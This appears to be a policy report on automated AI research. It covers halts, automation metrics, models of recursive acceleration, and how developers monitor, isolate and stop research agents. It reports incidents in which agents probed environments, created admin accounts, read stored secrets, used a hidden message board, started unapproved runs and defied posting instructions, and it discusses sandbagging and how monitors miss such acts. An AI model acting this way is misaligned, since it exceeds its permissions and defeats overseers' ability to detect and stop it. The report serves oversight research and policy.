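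The average success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, fell from 86% to 31% across four models. This is the most convincing result, because neither the training nor the gate used X-Teaming. Some of the other final tests overlap with the gate's tests, and the researchers ran each comparison only once. The gate is also fairly coarse. Its standard safety test uses 128 harmful requests, and a candidate that resists one more than its predecessor counts as safer.

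No gate can catch a fault that its tests do not measure. ReSI's gate did not test scientific reasoning, and one of the four models, Ministral, lost about five points on a set of difficult science questions even though both of its updates had passed the gate. OpenAI's sycophantic update got through in much the same way. The automated tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the model, and none of the pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

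Lonkar proposes a stricter gate. The developer would freeze each candidate update before drawing the test questions, use new questions every time, and check the automatic grader against a more trusted one on a separate sample, because an update can change a model's style in ways that raise its scores without improving its work. An update that passed would still go into limited use first. Lonkar's simulation illustrates how a gate can fail if it accepts a biased grader's scores without checking them, but Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

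A passed check can also go out of date. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which component versions each check covered, and marking a check as stale once a component it depends on changes. The previous version needs the same scrutiny. For example, ReSI keeps the current model when every candidate fails, which is safe only if the current model is sound. An update also has to be approved by someone or something that it cannot change.

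### Undoing the restriction itself

A halt can turn out to be a mistake, and even a justified one should end at some point, but lifting it does not undo all its effects. A competitor that kept working keeps the progress it made, and any safety research that stopped has lost time too. Some added demands on resources continue after work resumes, such as the extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring. After a long halt, the developer may also have to repeat its tests, because the software and permissions around the paused system will have changed.

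An expiry date ends a restriction automatically unless someone renews it, which guards against restrictions that remain only because nobody has lifted them. However, the date may arrive before anyone has fixed the fault, and a developer could wait for it. A review point requires someone to examine the evidence on a set date and decide whether to lift, narrow or extend the restriction. Bodkin and colleagues tie the end of a halt to a condition rather than a date. Under their proposed audits of human understanding, a team that fails stops work on the affected part, may appeal, and resumes once auditors have verified the remedy.

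It seems best to lift a halt on one faulty model only when a set condition is met, with regular reviews, because time alone does not repair the model. A general power to order halts is better suited to an expiry date, because whoever holds it may want to keep it after the emergency. Even with an expiry date, renewal can become a formality. When Robert Peel brought back income tax in Britain in 1842, he presented it as a temporary, three-year measure. The tax still formally expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

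To make renewal a real decision, the law could require the holder of the power to show how it has used that power, and have someone else decide whether to renew it. A power could also lapse in the middle of an incident. Keeping a restriction a week too long wastes time and money, but a week without it could be long enough for someone to steal a model's weights. A short automatic extension, available once and only while a halt is in force, would cover that gap without making the power permanent.

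## Which measurements show how far AI research has been automated?

Anyone deciding whether to halt automated research needs to know how much of the work AI does and whether this is making AI progress faster. A company could automate most of its coding and still progress at the old pace if something else held it back, such as a shortage of compute. Most published figures measure how much of the work AI does, and almost all of them come from the companies themselves.

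### What the companies publish

The best-known figure is Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges, which rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

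Redwood Research has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Coding is also only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster. The same work then takes 64% as long, so the engineer gets about 1.6 times as much done.

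Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Gains on single tasks can be much larger. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to speed up the code that trains a small model, the code ran about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But someone had already chosen the goal and how to score it, which is often the hard part of research.

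Anthropic's broadest figure is the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads", which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. "Leads" corresponds to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation, so people still supervised and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve such work without understanding it.

The jump from 1% to 26% in five months may exaggerate how suddenly things changed. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher. If many tasks were just short of "leads" in March, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all up to that level.

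OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Like the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to every human workday, this measures how much AI the company uses. An agent that runs for eight hours counts as one workday whether or not it produces anything useful, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

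OpenAI's data on finished tasks are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of difficulty, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though its compute had grown a great deal over the same period. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics.

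Some of these measurements also rely on AI to grade the work. A Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge its agents' tasks. Lenient grading would make the agents look better than they are. The main outside check on these measurements is the eleven weeks METR spent with Anthropic's data.

### Indicators that would reveal more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the state of human oversight. It recommends using several together because each has a different weakness.

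Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments also ask for the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. This would be a better measure than the share of code that AI writes, but it requires defining a contribution. Bodkin and colleagues define it as a meaningful unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training recipe. By this definition, hundreds of agent runs could add up to a single contribution.

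A high share of research work done by AI could be misleading, even if it is counted carefully. Suppose AI does everything except choose research directions, and progress is limited by how fast people can choose them. Automating that choice could greatly accelerate progress while raising the share by only a few percentage points.

Another metric is the capital share, meaning the percentage of R&D spending that goes on compute. It should rise as AI replaces human labour, and companies can calculate it from their existing accounts. But it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on compute has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to run larger experiments, the share rises to 89% without any further automation.

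A more detailed breakdown of R&D spending solves much of this problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues want to know how companies divide that spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. A growing share for running these systems would be fairly direct evidence of automation. The breakdown would also help economists estimate whether automated research can accelerate itself. Companies guard these numbers closely because competitors could learn a lot from them.

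Algorithmic efficiency measures progress rather than automation. If a company can reach last year's test score with half the compute, its efficiency has doubled. A large, sustained rise is one effect to expect if AI is speeding up research, but better data or larger training runs can also cause one. Some methods help mainly at large scale. One comparison found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times the compute. Efficiency also doesn't measure the best score a company can reach.

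The most useful indicator of whether people remain in control may be how much AI shapes high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run or deploy a model. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest a short survey each time staff approve such a decision. Staff would report whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and how people checked its work. They might play down AI's role to protect their reputations. Still, if the answers showed that staff adopted nearly every AI recommendation unchanged, the company would know that its formal approvals provided little oversight.

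Several other metrics concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

| Metric | What it would reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Hours spent on checking may not mean careful checking |
| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Whether review keeps up with output | Checks may catch human errors better than AI errors |
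| Attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | AI systems may hide their attempts |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Where people have given up a decision | Approval may be a formality where the rules require it |
| Detection rates in staged sabotage | Whether monitoring would catch an agent told to do harm | An agent told to do harm may behave unlike one that chooses to |

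If AI's role in a company's major decisions grew while defects in the AI's work also increased, the company would have good reason for concern, even if each trend looked tolerable alone.

### When progress would accelerate itself

Economists use a simple model to assess whether automated research would keep speeding up. Better software gives a company more or better AI researchers, but new improvements get harder to find. Economists compare these two effects using a quantity called the returns to research effort, written r. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gain in researchers and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates.

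Chan, Winter and colleagues write the model as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra labour speeds up progress, while β measures how quickly progress gets harder as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more research labour, so they assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, and r is λ divided by β.

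Ho and Whitfill estimated these values from the history of three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, and λ averaged 1.40 and β 1.01. With those averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to double training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.

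The table shows how much depends on r. It varies only λ, with β and the first doubling held fixed. The values of r below 1.4 are illustrative.

| r | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.6 | 4.5 months | 39 months | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| About 1.4 (average estimate) | 4.5 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |

At the average estimate, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks by the end of those 17 months. But the 17 months begin only when AI has fully automated AI research, which no company has achieved. The calculation also assumes that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data runs short. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

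The estimates of r are uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades. The estimates may be too high because compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some gains that look like better software may have come from more hardware. They may be too low because they mostly leave out post-training. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on papers, which is a rough proxy. The tenfold figure seems best treated as a demonstration of how quickly progress could accelerate under plausible values, not as a forecast.

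### How delay changes the picture

An improvement speeds up research only after it has reached an AI model that researchers can use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, September 2026) includes this delay in a mathematical model with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for an infection. If the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away.

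For example, suppose one step forward in AI capability could make researchers 6% more productive, but only half of that gain reaches the next model after testing, review and training. If the same step also makes further progress 2% harder, the reproduction number is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5.

If a development cycle takes four months, the effect can then grow by at most half every four months. Extra compute can bring the company closer to that limit but not past it. Cutting the cycle to two months would let the effect grow to 2.25 times its size in the same four months. Cycle length is therefore worth tracking separately, and it is easier to measure than most of the quantities above.

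The model also shows why a graph of benchmark scores can't show whether AI progress is feeding on itself. Just above 1, the effect grows so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Below 1, progress can still be very fast if a company keeps adding staff and compute. To tell the difference, researchers would have to measure over several cycles how much each improvement helps the next one and how quickly research is getting harder. Burtsev notes that existing evaluations do not yet identify how much each improvement helps the next.

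Measuring one company at a time could also miss self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements. Neither could sustain acceleration alone. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's papers, software and departing staff, the combined number is 1.1, and improvements grow as they pass between the companies.

Burtsev presents the paper's scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts. In some of them, the number rises above 1 for a while and then falls because the current approach to AI is running out of easy improvements.

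### Has the acceleration begun?

Benchmarks conflict on whether AI progress has recently sped up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single index of capability, believes a faster trend began in early 2024. The index appears to have risen fairly steadily since then. IFP, a US think tank, notes that it showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. Todd cautions that one unusually good result might come from a large increase in training compute that a company can't sustain. A developer's benchmarks may also favour the skills it has worked hardest on, so Epoch's index deserves more weight.

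Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast.

Anthropic staff say that they produce four times as much, but the company has estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift in productivity it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. It offers a guess that progress would double if staff worked about five times faster, so a real fourfold gain would bring Anthropic most of the way. Better surveys alone won't resolve the disagreement, because it is partly about how much it helps to work faster when experiments still take time and compute.

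METR's November estimate of a rough doubling does not necessarily contradict the August statement, since Anthropic had finished more models by November. But the estimate is uncertain and is based on easily checked tasks, where AI tends to improve fastest. Overall, the evidence suggests a moderate acceleration at one company that is not clearly visible across the industry.

A self-sustaining acceleration would be a much bigger change. Cunningham and co-authors define it as progress that would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues say their July 2026 analysis implies that the gains from automation have not reached that threshold, although newer systems are probably getting close.

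A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold back automated AI research. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a workday. If AI systems could match expert researchers without needing more compute than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They would all have to share the experimental compute that thousands of people use now.

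Whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion depends partly on how large the experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that it could not if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. Companies could help settle the question by publishing how their experimental compute has grown relative to the compute used in their largest training runs.

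### How the measurements can fail

Many of the proposed metrics lag behind events. The number of researchers, for instance, would fall only after AI had replaced them, and by then a government might have little time left to respond. Tests of research ability give earlier warning, but they are a poor guide to performance in real work, and they become too easy for newer models. METR could say only that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, because METR's tasks were too short to measure more.

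Companies may also skew the figures. They have commercial reasons to publish strong results and leave out weak ones, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that fear of government intervention could lead them to understate automation. A company could do so without lying, for example by classifying a task as human-led whenever someone clicks "approve". Companies will be more tempted to do this if regulators use one of these numbers to trigger a halt.

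Models may distort the results. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so tests for misbehaviour may understate it. A model could also fail research tasks on purpose (called sandbagging), which would lead its developer to underestimate how much it could automate. Comparing test results with everyday work can help detect a model that fails only in tests, but a model that held back everywhere would be much harder to catch.

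There is also no common standard for reporting. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of work AI does, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. They introduce a taxonomy of activities that could contribute to self-improvement. Toner and colleagues say the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Existing reporting laws do little to fix this, because they either cover internal research poorly or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

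The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to use Epoch AI's work in their measurements. Anthropic uses Epoch AI's scale to rate how much of each task Claude does, and OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of research tasks to classify its agents' output. But Anthropic reports shares of work and OpenAI counts tokens, so nobody can tell from these figures which company has automated more. A shared standard would have to specify the unit of measurement as well as the categories. OpenAI supports shared standards and says the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

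Some of the most useful figures are too sensitive to publish in detail. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a sharp acceleration at a single company, so at least one trusted body would need to see each company's figures.

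## How can a developer watch its research agents and stop them?

To catch and stop an agent that is doing something it shouldn't, a developer needs a record of what the agent is doing now, a person or program to read it, and a way to stop the agent and anything it has started. Figures on automation can't provide that record because they cover months of work across a whole company.

### What a developer can record

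Suppose a company asks a research agent to test a new mix of training data on a small model, using eight chips for two hours. The agent does this but also launches a larger training run that nobody asked for. Five kinds of records could contain traces of that run.

| Record | What it could contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other software) | A request to the cluster's scheduler for 64 more chips | What the new run does once it has started |
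| Activity on the machine | The commands that ran and the files that changed | Why the agent ran them |
| Network traffic | A large download from an internal data store | Whether the assigned task needed the data |
| Compute use | 72 busy chips instead of eight | What the chips are computing |
| Written reasoning | Possibly, the agent's purpose in starting the run | Anything the model does not write down |

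Heavy compute use could come from an ordinary large experiment, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the tool calls and the assigned task. Written reasoning is especially valuable because it can reveal an agent's purpose before it acts. But recent models have become harder to monitor, as OpenAI reports of GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fortune (2026) reports that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. Developers will therefore have to rely more on the other four records.

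The records also have to identify which agent did what. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned unusual requests made with research credentials. Responders only later connected it to the ExploitGym tests, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They could probably have stopped those runs much sooner if each credential had belonged to a single job.

OpenAI's plan after the incident includes keeping the same minimum set of records in all its research environments, covering permissions, network traffic and changes to the clusters' controls. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, and tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate job needs to touch.

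### Who reads the records

A model uses about 500,000 tokens on one workday's worth of research, and a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about three days to read them. No company can employ enough people to read everything that tens of thousands of agents produce, so other AI systems have to do most of the reading.

Using AI to read transcripts can also be expensive. METR (2026) used about $300 worth of AI per transcript to investigate the Hugging Face attack. At that rate, investigating 30,000 transcripts would cost around $9 million. Routine monitoring has to be far cheaper, so developers build it in stages.

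OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to AI investigators that use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

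Suppose 30,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and the first detector wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000. It will raise about 3,000 false alarms a day. If an AI investigator dismisses 99% of them, people will have 30 left to check, which takes 15 hours at half an hour each. However, if each stage catches 95% of the real problems that reach it, the two together catch only about 90%. Tuning the system to raise fewer false alarms will usually make it miss more real problems.

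Adding more AI reviewers helps less if they all make the same mistakes, and a survey by Pu and colleagues cites research that found correlated errors among AI judges. A more promising approach is to have the monitor point to its evidence so that a person can check it. The survey also describes AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can identify an agent's consequential decisions, including undisclosed changes, and locate the evidence for them. Monitors did better in most of the tested settings when they worked from a graph that linked each behaviour to its source in the record.

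### Review after the event and monitoring that can interrupt

In 2026, an OpenAI model built to work for very long periods found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. A review after the fact could explain what happened but could not make the method secret again.

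Review after the event still has advantages. Investigators have time to read whole transcripts, and once they know what to look for, they can search old records for it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that the model had probed its surroundings more often as training progressed, which nobody had noticed at the time.

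A monitor can also look better in hindsight than it would have performed at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, while investigating the attack, the company improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. This weakens the company's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied.

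To interrupt an agent, a monitor has to detect a problem while the agent is still working. Many older safeguards check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of actions that each look acceptable but together do something the user would never have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model and built a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

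Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. That rating seems generous, since a timeout stopped the command before it took effect. The results are also hard to interpret because the test was small and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour.

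How quickly a developer can halt its agents depends on staff as well as software. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so a halt should come within about an hour of the flag. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the first alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the 956 stored secrets.

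This would still depend on someone answering the page, so OpenAI is working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if the people on call do not respond within a short time. That seems sensible for evaluations, which a company can usually run again. Stopping a large training run this way would lose more work, although regular checkpoints would limit the loss.

### From blocking one action to suspending a class of training

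The narrowest way to intervene is to block a single action. In the example of the unauthorised training run, the company's software would refuse the request for 64 chips. OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attack transcript it tested. But thousands of unattended agents have no user to ask, so the reviewer would have to block by default. Blocking an action also leaves the agent running, with the same task and all its other permissions.

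Stopping the agent's job may not stop other work the agent started. If the agent had already launched the second training run, the scheduler would treat that run as a separate job and keep it running. Pu and colleagues recommend checking whether delegated processes stop too. To check quickly, responders need a record of which agent started each job.

Access can also remain after a job is stopped. At 16:48 UTC on 19 July, an agent created an administrator account on one of OpenAI's internal services. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 49 minutes later, but they did not delete the account until 00:55 the next morning. In the seven hours between, any agent that was still running and had the account's details could in principle have used it.

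Revoking credentials closes off this kind of access, and is particularly important for research agents because of the insider-level access that Sarma and colleagues warn about. Revocation prevents new requests, but it doesn't stop a program that already has everything it needs. The unauthorised training run, for example, could finish if it already had its chips and data. Responders also have to find every credential, including any that the agents created or copied.

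Cutting off tools or network access limits what an agent can affect. An agent cannot send data to another company without a network connection or run programs without code execution. The model can still generate text, and work continues on machines inside the cut-off area. Harmless jobs that need the same connection also stop, so staff may hesitate to use this measure.

A developer can also withdraw a model from internal use. This stops every agent that runs on the model, including those that have done nothing wrong. Agents running on other models continue, as do those on other versions of the same model unless the company finds and stops them. Code the model has already written stays in use, and removing it requires a rollback. In the example, the unauthorised run would continue because it is training a different model.

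The broadest of these measures is to suspend a whole class of training, such as reinforcement learning on all frontier models. This stops those models from changing, but anyone can still use the existing versions. If a company is worried about what its current models are doing, it has to stop inference as well, as OpenAI did in September but not in August.

A broad halt is easier to carry out quickly because nobody has to work out which jobs are involved. A narrow halt disrupts less work, so staff may be more willing to use it on weak evidence. When the source of the problem is unclear, it seems best to stop broadly and then let work resume piece by piece, which is roughly what OpenAI did after 20 July. The targeted shutdown tools OpenAI is building should make it easier to stop the right jobs the first time.

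### Isolated research environments

Monitoring works better when a misbehaving agent has limited access to other systems. OpenAI now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which imitate separate computers and restrict access to the real machine underneath. Separate network controls protect each sandbox and the wider cluster. Outbound connections can reach only a short list of approved destinations. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing services that many sandboxes share.

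The two sets of controls have to be independent. For example, if two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month and their failures are unrelated, the chance of both failing in the same month is one in 10,000. If both rely on the same service, one flaw in it could open both, and the chance of both failing could be close to 1% again. OpenAI therefore assumes in its rules that an attacker, or an agent, may take over any single machine or service.

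This protection slows research. Some of OpenAI's workloads needed changes before they could resume after the July incident, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It applies the strictest rules to Astra and to all other cyber work. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI classified as having critical hacking abilities.

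Isolation also restricts research for as long as it is in place. An agent that could once fetch any web page now has to use stored copies for high-risk work, and other research projects need case-by-case approval for live access. Poorly maintained isolation can even encourage the behaviour it is supposed to contain. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their environment when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken, so an isolated environment needs to contain everything its tasks require.

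### Four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposed four safeguards for automated AI research more than a year before these incidents. They came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

Two of the safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point where giving up AI agents would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, the developer should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems. It should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, and have a plan to restrict suspicious agents and shut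 them down if necessary.

The other two should be in place before agents can rapidly improve AI systems to the point where those systems could cause a catastrophe, such as tens of millions of deaths. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with fairly little compute and no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. The developer should quickly tell its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that arises from AI-accelerated research, including risks seen only in internal models. It should also protect its critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

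Clymer and colleagues describe the two thresholds as communication tools rather than triggers for action, and the safeguards are not binding. The published figures on automation can't show whether a company has crossed the first threshold, because they don't compare the effect of losing AI agents with that of losing staff. But AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, so it would be unwise to assume the threshold is far away. The paper warned in April 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

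Companies have made the most visible progress on detecting misuse. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal coding agents and what it considered its riskiest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all inference with tools. OpenAI aims to monitor reasoning in every workload where a model has tools, and it has extended similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. Anthropic's new classifier for escape attempts serves a similar purpose. These systems mostly look for bad behaviour, and a limit on each agent's compute would catch an unauthorised training run more directly.

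OpenAI has isolated its research environments and tightened access to model weights, but Clymer and colleagues expected that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of work. OpenAI has also disclosed its incidents publicly, though often weeks after the first signs. The proposed duty to inform governments would apply as soon as a serious risk emerged, even if it had not led to an incident.

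Human understanding is probably the requirement furthest from being met. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them, but AI systems already read most of the records and grade many of the tests. Without them, most of the agents' work would go unread, so the realistic choice is to keep using them and test them on cases where people already know the answer.

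### Why controls need checking after every update

Pu and colleagues define controllability by whether an intervention has its intended effect. A command that stopped last month's agent may not stop the current one, even if the command is unchanged.

For example, suppose an agent does all its work in a single process, and the stop command ends that process. An update then lets the agent queue tasks for other machines. The command still ends the original process and the control panel shows that the agent has stopped, but the other machines keep working through the queue. Tests of research ability would not have revealed this problem, and the update may have improved the agent's results on all of them.

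An agent's behaviour can also change while its model weights stay the same. Some agents keep a library of skills, or reusable instructions, and the survey cites evidence that changes to this library can alter behaviour. A safety check on the model alone would miss this, so the developer has to confirm that the running system matches the approved one, including its stored instructions, memories and permissions.

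Corrections can fail to carry over in the same way. Removing a bad instruction from an agent's memory does not remove copies that a newer version has inherited, and if the developer has since trained the instruction into the weights, there is no text left to delete. Pu and colleagues recommend different checks for each case. Engineers can remove a written memory and test whether copies still influence the agent. They can unload an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be loaded separately, and compare the results. Once the adapter has been merged into the model, they have to test how the merged model and any model derived from it behave.

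The risk is greatest when a system can change the procedure that produces its own updates, because one update could then weaken the oversight of the next. The survey recommends keeping final approval, the highest-level permissions and the power to restore an earlier version where the system cannot modify them. AHE, one of the systems it describes, follows part of this advice by keeping its verifier and activity tracer out of the editable parts.

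This advice is an inference from cases of tampering, and its effectiveness still has to be tested. Most studies of systems that revise their own improvement procedure focus on whether the system becomes more capable, and few also test whether people can still intervene. The case for rechecking therefore rests more on reasoning about how these systems work than on direct evidence, but a check is much less trouble than discovering during an emergency that a stop command no longer works. Because the software and permissions around an agent can change much more often than its model, a developer would need to automate most of these checks and run them whenever any part of the system changes.

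## What should trigger a halt, and what should allow work to resume?

OpenAI's staff saw agents using a hidden message board in May 2026, but the tests continued, apparently because no rule required anyone to stop them. An "if-then" commitment is meant to provide such a rule. Developers promise in advance that if a specific event occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability, they will take a specific action, such as stopping training.

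### From coordinated pausing to company frameworks

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early and detailed plan for pausing, with five steps. Developers first test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers, once told of the failure, pause similar work too. During the pause, the first developer seals off the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards. Developers resume work only when specified safety thresholds are reached.

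Under the scheme, developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They cannot do this once the weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett advise against publishing the weights of frontier models. They describe four ways to run the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, and a legal duty.

They don't specify how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or which other models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% thought AI labs should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But nobody has defined "sufficiently", which makes the statement easy to agree with.

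The leading companies later wrote commitments that bind only themselves. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. The table compares how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treat automated AI research.

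| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
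| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Tighter security, and a reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Published risk reports and safety plans, with a pause only in limited circumstances |

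Of these, only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework plainly instructs the company to stop, and OpenAI still called the framework its foundation in May 2026. However, its speed-based measure would respond late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for three months before anyone declared the threshold crossed, the company would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

OpenAI's framework has the same instruction for critical hacking abilities. After the August slowdown, OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it formally classified Astra as critical. The commitment probably had some effect, but OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided that it had met them.

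### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

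Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried that moving away from firm thresholds could let danger build up gradually, without any single moment that raised the alarm.

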